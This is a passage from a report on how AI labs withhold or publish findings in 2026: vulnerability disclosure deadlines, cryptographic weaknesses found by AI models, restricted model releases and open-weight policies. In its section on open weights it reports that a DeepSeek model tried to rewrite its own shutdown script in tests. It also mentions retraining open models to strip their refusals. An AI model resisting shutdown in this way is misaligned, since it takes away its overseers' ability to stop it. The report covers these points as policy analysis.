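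Finders have also had trouble keeping to the timetable. In June, the security company VulnCheck noticed that ten of Anthropic's findings were still unpublished after the 90-day limit. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that serious flaws remained unpublished past the deadline and gave the maintainers another 30 days. The extension was considerate to overworked volunteers, but vendors feel less pressure to meet a deadline if they learn that the finder may not keep to it.

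AI has also made secrecy less useful. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says that different people increasingly find the same bugs, so a flaw may not stay private for 90 days. A patch can also reveal the flaw it fixes, because attackers can compare the old and new code. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports the programmer Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such public clues into working attacks.

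Both Anthropic and Project Zero responded by shortening their deadlines. From January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, with longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero would publish every flaw after a fixed period. This period starts at 90 days and falls to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. The team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and can no longer negotiate over each one.

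Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about what to do after a patch comes out. Anthropic will generally wait 30 days before publishing full details, so that users have time to install the patch. Project Zero has dropped its own 30-day wait because it thinks attackers can learn the details from the patch almost immediately. But its fixed period can keep some reports private for longer. If a vendor patches a flaw on day 47, for example, Project Zero now publishes on day 90 instead of day 77.

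Vendors warned Project Zero that cutting the deadline immediately could expose users to unfixed flaws. They also thought that engineers might neglect more serious bugs with later deadlines, or that companies would stop trying to meet a date they considered impossible. Silvanovich adopted the gradual schedule partly for these reasons. A hurried update can also break the system it is supposed to protect.

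Valsorda thinks the old exchange may be over. If maintainers and attackers can run the same models, an outsider's report is no longer rare, and keeping it secret protects users much less. He would put the effort into separating real flaws from false reports and fixing them quickly. His argument is strongest for bugs that widely available models can find. If only a few labs have a model that can find a flaw, withholding the details can still give the maintainer a head start.

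## What AI labs now withhold about their models' capabilities

AI models began finding mathematical flaws in ciphers in 2026. Anthropic published some of its models' attacks in full, but by December both Anthropic and OpenAI had findings they would describe only in outline. Replacing a flawed cipher can take years, so a 90-day disclosure deadline like the one for software flaws would expire long before most users were safe.

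### The attacks Anthropic published

Experts had thought that recovering a key from HAWK-256, the smallest version of the HAWK signature scheme, would take about 2^64 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that 2^38 were enough, which makes key recovery about 67 million times easier. Anthropic noted that larger versions remained impractical to attack and that doubling the key size would restore the lost security, but longer keys would remove much of HAWK's appeal. The designers withdrew HAWK from the US standards contest. Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, a post for the security company Entrust, found this encouraging because the contest had worked as intended.

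On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The US government chose two schemes, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, to replace cryptography that a large quantum computer could break. Both rely on lattice problems that are extremely hard to solve, and both use lattices with extra structure to keep their keys short. One of the papers presents a quantum algorithm, found by an internal Claude model, for certain problems on structured lattices. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, so it grows far more slowly than exponentially as the lattices get larger. The other three support the security of some lattice systems.

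The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the algorithm did not break either standard. It expected the attack to improve, but advised organisations to continue adopting post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, wrote in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that the attack would need "computational resources of astronomical proportions" to threaten systems in use, and that it gives ordinary computers no new advantage. Anthropic was a little more worried, and said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind the two standards in the long run (quoted in Otto, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant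 encryption*, 2026).

### The weaknesses Anthropic and OpenAI kept back

On 2 December, the NSA urged operators of US national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. In a joint statement with two other US government bodies, it added that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies backed the call the same day. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that the *Financial Times* then named OpenAI and Anthropic as the source of the discoveries, and that both companies confirmed it on 5 December.

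Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some cryptography while testing unreleased models, and that these weaknesses did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They also did not name the models or the affected cryptography (Alspach, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk*). They did say that they would finish replacing the cryptography in their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

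The government had asked the labs to stop looking for such weaknesses. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. VandeHei found it unclear whether every lab had agreed to pause, but anonymous sources in *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, said all three had. Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October, and Google had almost stopped such research in November.

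Pausing research goes further than withholding results. Goldwasser supports careful disclosure, particularly when people need time to assess a discovery and protect themselves, but opposes slowing the research. She argues that cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of open inquiry and attempted attacks, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her a commercial interest in the field, though her argument does not depend on it. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her to defend testing their models, even though both had reportedly paused their research.

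Goldwasser's point about containment also implies a limit to what withholding can achieve. A foreign lab that finds the same weaknesses will not need Anthropic's or OpenAI's methods. The two companies acknowledged this when they wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs". Secrecy can still be worthwhile if it lasts until most users have switched to safer cryptography.

### The rule the labs seem to follow

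Neither company has published a rule for deciding which attacks to withhold, but their choices in 2026 suggest one.

| Finding | Is the affected system in use? | Could anyone carry out the attack now? | What the labs released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on HAWK | No | Yes, against the smallest version | A paper and demonstration code |
| Attack on a version of AES with 7 of its 10 rounds | No, only the full cipher | No, it would need 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker | A paper and a record of the model's reasoning |
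| Quantum attack on structured lattices | Yes, in the new standards | No, it would need a quantum computer far beyond today's | Papers with computer-checked proofs |
| Weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet | Yes | Officials and the labs say there is no immediate threat | Confirmation that the weaknesses exist |

The labs appear to publish an attack unless it could help someone break a system before its users can replace it. In that case, they tell the government, help warn the public and keep the method secret. The HAWK case suggests that they do not withhold an attack just because it works, and the lattice case suggests that they do not withhold one just because people use the system. But all three published findings came from Anthropic, so they are weak evidence of what OpenAI would do.

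This rule resembles coordinated disclosure, but it has no deadline. Anthropic publishes software flaws after a set period, but the companies gave no date or condition for publishing the cryptographic weaknesses. They could wait for users to switch, but that would take years. The US government expects its own agencies to finish switching by 2030, and Google aims for 2029.

Even then, publication might do harm. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later. Replacing a cipher protects new messages but not copies already recorded, so a published method could expose old secrets long after everyone had switched. Digital signatures are easier to deal with, because software can stop accepting the old kind.

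Two labs made such findings separately, but they did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses. If they had, a third lab with a similar model could probably find them too, and the more labs that know a secret, the sooner it is likely to get out. If they had found different ones, there may be many more to discover.

The companies also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Without these safeguards, a customer could use the models to rediscover what the labs were withholding. The safeguards would have to let cryptographers test their own designs, which often involves the same mathematics.

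### Restricting a model and redacting a report

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because of its hacking ability. It announced the model and let selected organisations use it to secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anyone could therefore read Anthropic's claims about what the model could do, but few could test them.

Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in June. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but thought the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. That partly supports the restriction, since exploiting a flaw is what does the damage. But the restriction on this level of ability was brief. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on 9 June, about two months after announcing Mythos Preview.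 Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

The Five Eyes, an alliance of intelligence agencies from five English-speaking countries, doubted that restrictions like this could last and warned that advanced hacking models were months away from wide availability. CyberScoop observed in its report on the warning that a restricted model can soon have a free equivalent. A short delay may still help defenders who use it to find and fix flaws, as Project Glasswing's members could.

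Anthropic has also withheld evidence of how much AI is speeding up its research. It gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of this speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers accelerate too.

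Someone who fears that AI is advancing too quickly could sincerely give that reason, but a company that only wanted to stay ahead of its competitors would withhold the same evidence and could give the same reason. By contrast, a secret attack on internet cryptography does little to help a company sell AI models.

### Whether withholding has become a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink looked for evidence of norms in the justifications people give. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI felt obliged to explain why they had looked for weaknesses in cryptography. They argued that testing a model before release shows what it can do, that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, and that people come to trust ciphers that survive attacks. They spent only half a sentence on their decision not to publish their methods, and did not defend it. In 2019, OpenAI had needed to explain at length why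 it was withholding GPT-2.

The critics did not challenge that decision either. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reported that large companies and independent experts opposed the government's proposed controls on research as harmful to national security. Goldwasser called for responsible disclosure rather than immediate publication. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, told people to take the NSA's warning seriously and said that his company could not give them all the details "yet", which suggests that he expected the secrecy to end.

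This is fairly good evidence of a narrow norm against publishing practical attacks on cryptography that people still depend on. The norm probably built on coordinated disclosure for software flaws, which many of the people involved already accepted. But the evidence is mostly one joint statement and a few days of reaction to it. A better test will come if a lab publishes such an attack and others have to decide whether to condemn it.

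Evidence of a broader norm is much weaker. Anthropic felt it had to explain its redactions from the METR report, which suggests that people still expect companies to disclose this kind of information. Anthropic also published a long explanation for restricting Mythos Preview, which advertised the model's power much as OpenAI's explanation for restricting GPT-2 had.

### Commercial secrecy

AI companies withheld information about their models before those models could find flaws in ciphers. When OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, training data, training method and computing power. OpenAI cited competition and safety, but Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told *The Verge* that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition.

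Google DeepMind, once among the most open of the large labs, followed a similar course. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the lab had introduced a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI, and had become more reluctant to publish work that could help competitors or make Google's Gemini model look bad. Neither reason concerns public safety. The delay could still make a safety norm easier to follow, because researchers used to asking permission to publish will be less surprised by another reason for refusal.

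A company that cared only about its own interests would keep its training methods secret, so the GPT-4 report is poor evidence of a safety norm. But such a company might well publish an attack on a widely used cipher, because this would bring it great prestige and reveal little that helps competitors build better models. By keeping its attack secret, Anthropic gave up some credit of the kind it had received for HAWK.

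However, Anthropic and OpenAI gave up less than it seems by withholding their methods. The public still learned that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet, so the companies got much of the publicity without the usual scrutiny of their work. They also avoided the blame, and perhaps the lawsuits, that would have followed if criminals had used a published method to steal money.

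### Government pressure

Government pressure explains the cryptography case better than commercial motives do. The two companies consulted officials on what to disclose and when, so outsiders cannot tell which parts of the secrecy the companies chose themselves. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that encryption was a special case because the government had "such a strong interest" in it. He said that deciding "who sees what when" was properly the government's job. His argument gives OpenAI a reason to obey the government, but it would not lead the company to withhold a dangerous finding that officials did not care about.

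The government can also pressure the companies to comply with its requests. VandeHei reports that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. A lab that ignored a request about cryptography might reasonably worry that its next model would be rejected.

Some of the labs' restraint came before any pressure from government officials, though. Anthropic warned HAWK's designers before it published, and its post suggested that academia, government and industry would all have to help decide what to do about attacks on systems in use. Both companies say they reported the later weaknesses promptly. Officials could not have asked them to withhold a discovery that the government did not know about. It seems likely that the labs chose to be cautious and officials then pushed them from withholding results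 to pausing research.

The NSA may soon replace requests with rules. According to The Jerusalem Post, it is considering requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work in the AI industry, limiting how commercial users can use AI to find weaknesses in ciphers, and reviewing any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The early review resembles the voluntary scheme of 1981, but clearances would go much further, and governments have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

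If the rules became compulsory, the labs' behaviour would be weaker evidence of their norms. A researcher might withhold an attack because they thought it was right, or only to keep a clearance. As with virologists after 2014, better evidence would come from people the rules did not cover.

### Other labs

Google told officials about its progress, reportedly paused its research and joined the companies calling for post-quantum cryptography. But it has not publicly confirmed any comparable finding, and it did not sign the joint statement of 5 December.

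Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, are harder to assess. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the list of companies that joined the call on 2 December: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Meta and xAI are not on the list, and neither Reuters nor Axios named them among the labs the NSA had asked to pause. Perhaps they had found nothing, or officials did not think their models were capable enough. The list shows only which companies urged users to switch, and a company could do that without promising to withhold anything.

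No Chinese company was on the list either. This is unsurprising for an American initiative with links to the NSA, but the arrangement left out some of the labs most likely to make similar discoveries. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the US House Homeland Security Committee, said in response to the Five Eyes warning that China was months, or even weeks, from matching American AI. If he is right, any norm against publishing such attacks would depend heavily on Chinese labs. They would need their own reasons to accept it, because a rule that helps the NSA keep its advantage is unlikely to appeal to them. Even without a norm, the Chinese government might prefer to keep a valuable attack secret, which would protect the method from criminals but not protect other countries from China.

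### What the secrecy costs

Outsiders cannot check the withheld December findings as they could the HAWK code and the lattice proofs, so the public must rely mainly on the word of the companies and governments. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the discovery was new and valid, but his agency had learned of it from the NSA. The joint statement did not even include hashes like those Anthropic had published for its secret reports on software flaws.

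Missing evidence can also make a company look safer than it is. METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. In October 2026, it reported that examples left out of the public version had led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Giving a trusted evaluator access to withheld evidence is therefore a safeguard, but only if the evaluator is free to publish its conclusions.

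Rumours had spread before the labs confirmed anything. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, traces many of them to a misreading of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had predicted that labs were "sitting on one or more bombshells". The vague official warning then caused further alarm, and the price of Bitcoin, which depends on cryptographic signatures, fell sharply.

Some people also linked the warning to the wrong discovery. On 2 December, Otto connected it with Anthropic's lattice papers, which raised doubts about the new post-quantum standards. Three days later, the companies explained that the warning and the papers were unrelated and that the weaknesses were in older cryptography. Anyone who believed there was a link might have delayed adopting the new standards, which the NSA wanted people to adopt.

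Defenders also have to guess which systems to replace first. Prince told people to assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common kind of public-key cryptography. In a post that Tsai quotes, Valsorda inferred from the wording of the NSA's guidance that elliptic curves with 256-bit keys were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. He thought RSA and a larger elliptic curve might be acceptable as a stopgap. An organisation whose old equipment cannot run post-quantum cryptography could switch to RSA for a few years if Valsorda is right, but would waste its effort if Prince is.

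The guidance also revealed something about the attack. Valsorda inferred that it probably ran on ordinary computers, because nobody had mentioned the progress in quantum computing that a quantum attack would need. Capable attackers can read the same documents, draw the same conclusions and concentrate on the most promising targets. The labs could hardly avoid this, since people needed to know roughly what to replace.

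Secrecy also concentrates knowledge. The people who understand the weaknesses work for a few companies and government agencies, while most academic cryptographers, who might find a better defence or spot a mistake, don't know what the weaknesses are. The NSA's proposals would narrow the group further, because the US government normally grants clearances only to its own citizens and many cryptographers are not American. Requiring researchers to show their work to the NSA first would also give a codebreaking agency early knowledge of every significant attack, including any it might prefer to use before anyone fixed the weakness.

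## Model weights: closed and open release as competing norms

The AI industry has two competing norms for releasing model weights. The labs that kept cryptographic attacks secret in 2026 also keep the weights of their best models private, and neither their customers nor their closest rivals expect them to apologize. Other developers expect weights to be public, and when one of them considers withholding some, it first gives a public assurance that it still believes in openness.

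### Selling access instead of sharing weights

Anthropic runs Claude on its own servers, where automated systems screen requests for signs of hacking or biological weapons work, and the company can close customers' accounts, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argues for letting people use a system at arm's length, so that they benefit from its safe capabilities without getting the dangerous ones. The developer has to restrict what people can use the system for and stop them from modifying or reverse engineering it to escape those restrictions. Shevlane thinks this works best when the system runs on the developer's own servers, because users can tamper with software on their own machines.

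His argument treats AI software as both a tool and information. Unlike a scientific finding, a model can be useful to millions of people while its weights stay secret. This makes closed weights easier to defend to researchers who value openness. When OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 in 2019, it could offer the public only weaker versions, but in 2020 it began selling access to GPT-3 without releasing its weights.

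Controlled access does not fully contain a closed model's capabilities, because customers can train their own models on its answers. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of doing this with Anthropic's Fable to improve its Kimi K3 model, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Companies also make money from controlled access, which gives critics a reason to doubt the safety argument for it.

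### Who publishes weights

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, where DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba publish weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the most capable open-weight model at the end of 2026. Paris-based Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October. In the United States, the start-up Thinking Machines released Inkling and Inkling-Small. Amazon followed in December with Ergo, which it presented as an American alternative to the Chinese models.

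Some developers release open weights on principle. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) calls safe open-weight models public goods and argues that people should be able to shape their own models because they know best what AI should do in their jobs. Others have commercial reasons. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution points out in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot can keep selling subscriptions and access to Kimi K3 even after other companies start hosting it. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) adds that publishing attracts investors and talent, and that Chinese start-ups have too few chips to serve all their users while training the next model. A company that publishes for these reasons may stop once it has enough chips and customers.

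Several companies release the weights of some models and keep others closed. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, but kept its best models closed. It had postponed the release to run more safety tests. Its researchers also trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and concluded that it still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. Google likewise publishes the weights of its small Gemma models and keeps Gemini closed.

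Meta became more cautious about open release. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a manifesto for open-source AI in 2024, but a year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

Companies at the frontier tend to keep their best models closed and release the weights of weaker ones, while those behind the frontier tend to release the weights of their best. This fits Beckert's point that competition can make organisations less alike. Because each group is doing what suits its market position, it is hard to tell how much a norm influences either.

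### The case for open weights

Researchers who have a model's weights can examine its internal workings, retrain it, and repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later. A customer of a closed service can do only what the developer allows, and the developer can change or withdraw the model. Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims without its permission. But Landay, an expert quoted in *Scientific American*, warns that an open model's training data and history can remain hidden, so its users may not know what is in it.

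Webster notes that OpenAI and Anthropic now face competition from cheaper models that customers can adapt and run on their own machines. Newsroom America cites Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, who thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a massive concentration of power.

Openness also protects users from depending on a few suppliers. In *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, Wei (2026) argues that closed models are not inherently safer, citing an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The incident shows that a supplier's safeguards can fail its customers just when they need help, though a single case can't show which kind of model does more good overall.

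Even Anthropic's chief executive accepts part of this case. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and denies that Anthropic ever wanted to ban open weights. He wrote this after many technology companies had signed a letter supporting open models and some people had accused Anthropic of trying to protect its business. He evidently thought that being seen as opposed to open weights would hurt the company, which suggests that the openness norm still influences companies that don't follow it.

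### The case against

Nobody can take back model weights once they are published. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. After its release, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. Its distributors eventually withdrew it, but copies still circulate.

Safeguards are also weaker in open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it. If a model does refuse, users can retrain it to comply, which researchers have found surprisingly easy. A downloaded model also runs without the filters on the developer's servers. In a test by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, one DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script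 40 per cent of the time without such filters and 12 per cent of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

Finally, a developer cannot see what people do with a downloaded model, which makes open models dangerous but also makes the danger hard to measure. Transformer reported some cyberattacks involving DeepSeek's models but few concrete cases of serious harm, and thought v3.2, the version it was discussing, was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. More recent models are capable enough. In an October 2026 study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases of the browser. The evidence against open weights is therefore much stronger on the models' capabilities than on their actual use by criminals.

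### How far open models lag behind

If open models trail closed ones, defenders have some time to prepare before anyone can download a model with a given capability. Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning researcher, estimated the overall lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), using benchmark scores collected by the company Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI measures the lag with its own index, which combines many benchmarks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 public and private benchmarks.

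| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro with the best publicly available closed models | About 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo with the same models | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Overall capability | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
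| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The gap between scores on public and private benchmarks suggests that some open models do better on familiar tests than on new problems, perhaps because their training data included the questions or similar ones. If so, three months may understate the lag. The labs also have stronger unreleased models, so anyone with early access to them gets a longer head start.

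A six-month lead for closed models is enough time to fix a good deal of software. It is twice Project Zero's old 90-day deadline, so a defender with early access to a closed model could find and report a flaw, and users could install the patch, before attackers could download a model of similar ability. But six months is far too short to replace a cipher, and software maintainers were already struggling to keep up with AI-found flaws in 2026. The Firefox study also shows that attackers can use the patches themselves to develop attacks.

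Defenders have time to prepare because open developers have fewer chips and less money, so their models lag behind closed ones. Nobody has promised that this delay will last. AISI warns that open models' growing hacking skills create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". If developers agreed to wait before publishing weights, that norm could make the delay more dependable.

### Thresholds, delays and filtered data

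By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These policies typically set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a company has to add protections. None of the twelve was Chinese. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that applies this idea to weights. Under the policy, DeepSeek approves the hosted service and the weights separately. If it might publish a model, it tests that model without the filters that run on its servers. The tests cover hacking, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. DeepSeek assigns one of three levels for each kind of risk, according to 程 (2026) in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

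| Level | How the model compares with others | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Routine safety tests |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analysis against fixed "red lines", strict safeguards, and approval by the company's ethics committee. DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | No release unless the analysis finds an adequate safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally |

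The levels depend on what other companies do. If a rival publishes a more dangerous model, DeepSeek can treat its own next model as L1, so the least cautious developer sets the standard for everyone with such a rule. When closed labs release something better, a model that DeepSeek was holding back at L3 may also drop to L2 without becoming any safer. DeepSeek can reasonably argue that a weaker version of what people can already download adds little risk. But then only the fixed red lines can stop a dangerous model. Outsiders cannot see how the company measures a model's distance from those lines, and its ethics committee consists mainly of its own staff.

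Thinking Machines proposes a more deliberate delay. It would first offer a capable model through a monitored service, let customers adapt it on the company's servers, and give vetted defenders early access. It would publish the weights only when tests of the model and the state of society's defences justified it. The company has not yet had to make a hard choice under this policy. Its Inkling model was not at the frontier, and the company judged that publishing it was unlikely to add much risk after internal tests, outside tests by four organisations and an attempt to train the model to be as dangerous as possible.

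Moonshot already waits a short time after launching a model before publishing its weights. It launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and it allowed the same 11 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro in the autumn. During the first gap, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found the model much weaker at hacking than the best closed models. Eleven days was enough for a preliminary test, but would not have given defenders time to act on a worrying result.

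A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, which leaves less for anyone to unlock. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The researchers used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents about biological threats, and a second program then selected which to remove. The filtered models knew much less about such threats and did just as well on unrelated subjects. When the researchers tried to restore the knowledge, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, had usually failed within a few dozen steps.

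The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a prompt or through a search tool. It is also unclear whether the result holds for a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is more than 400 times as large and may be able to infer information missing from its training data.

Moonshot has tried filtering on that scale. It removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and exercises but kept general programming, and said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0 per cent on the company's hacking test, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures. The reduction is modest, and the filtered model still beat its predecessor. Filtering probably works less well for hacking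 than for biology because finding flaws in programs takes much the same skill as writing programs. The score doesn't show how much of the lost ability retraining could restore.

Tencent took a slightly different approach with Hy4 in November, limiting the cybersecurity material in its training data to defensive work, as Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) describes. InternetUA's account adds that Tencent would publish the weights later with a safety report.

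As a compromise, Amodei proposes mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, objects that this amounts to a ban on open weights. When a model fails the test, a closed developer can add filters to its servers and try again, but an open developer has to change the model itself, which is harder. The same test could therefore stop many more open models than closed ones. If filtering training data worked reliably, the objection would be much weaker.

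### Whether Chinese labs are adapting the norm

Chinese labs are critical actors, but it is too simple to describe them as either adopting or rejecting a norm. In *How Ideas Spread*, the international relations scholar Amitav Acharya argues that people more often reshape a foreign norm to fit their existing beliefs than accept or reject it whole. He calls this localisation. Local advocates present the norm in familiar terms, drop the parts that clash with local beliefs and attach the rest to existing practice.

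His cases come from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), whose members strongly oppose interference in one another's affairs. In the 1990s they adapted a European idea of common security into a regional forum for informal talks, which left their sovereignty intact. A proposal to let members comment on one another's internal problems clashed directly with non-interference, and most members rejected it.

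For Chinese AI labs, the foreign norm is that a responsible lab keeps powerful weights private and sells access to the model. DeepSeek's policy falls between copying this norm, which would mean closing its best models, and rejecting it, which would mean publishing everything as before. It reaffirms the company's commitment to open weights, then makes an exception for models that are too dangerous. Its red lines come from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so the company can justify caution by citing Chinese experts instead of American competitors. Moonshot also defended open weights as good for security when it announced its restrictions. These responses are close to what Acharya would predict.

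The state's official position combines openness and control in a similar way. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness". Some observers took this as an endorsement of open weights whatever the risk, but Webster traces the phrase to a 2017 government plan that predates today's language models, and notes that Xi's next point was about ensuring "security and controllability". Webster thinks the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

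Chinese state media have since described the labs' restrictions as a local achievement. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes a Beijing professor who calls the restrictions "not an abandonment of open sourcing" but stricter thresholds for the most advanced systems. The article also complains that some people, including Amodei, exaggerate the risks of Chinese open models. Ma reports that the developer MiniMax removed some capabilities from the public version of its M4 model, which had broken published cryptographic schemes in tests, and would provide them only to approved research institutions in China. OpenAI and Anthropic also reserve their models' strongest hacking abilities for trusted users, but MiniMax decides whom to trust by nationality.

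Explanations other than localisation are possible. About a week before Moonshot announced its restrictions, the Chinese government proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws. Moonshot may have been preparing for the law, since anyone abroad can download open weights. Chinese companies also had reason to reassure foreign customers, because American officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese models. Acharya's theory is also hard to disprove, because almost any partial adoption can count as localisation.

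DeepSeek's commitment may be weaker than its policy suggests. According to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), the company had removed the document from its website by the day after publication, leaving readers to rely on saved copies. Stronger evidence of a norm would be DeepSeek or Moonshot building a frontier model, withholding the weights and losing customers as a result.

Webster thinks Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, and infers that it did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. He doubts that fear of dissidents using the models would lead it to intervene, because it already monitors the internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. He considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible reason. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) found that state support had contributed substantially to the growth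 of China's open models but was not guaranteed to continue.

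## How withholding norms weaken and fail

DeepSeek removed its policy on withholding weights from its website within a day of publishing it, and any lab can drop such a policy about as easily as it adopted it. Finnemore and Sikkink's norm life cycle ends when people follow a norm without debating it, so it has no stage for decline. Later scholars have tried to add one, mostly by studying rules that governments once accepted and then broke.

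### How norms decline

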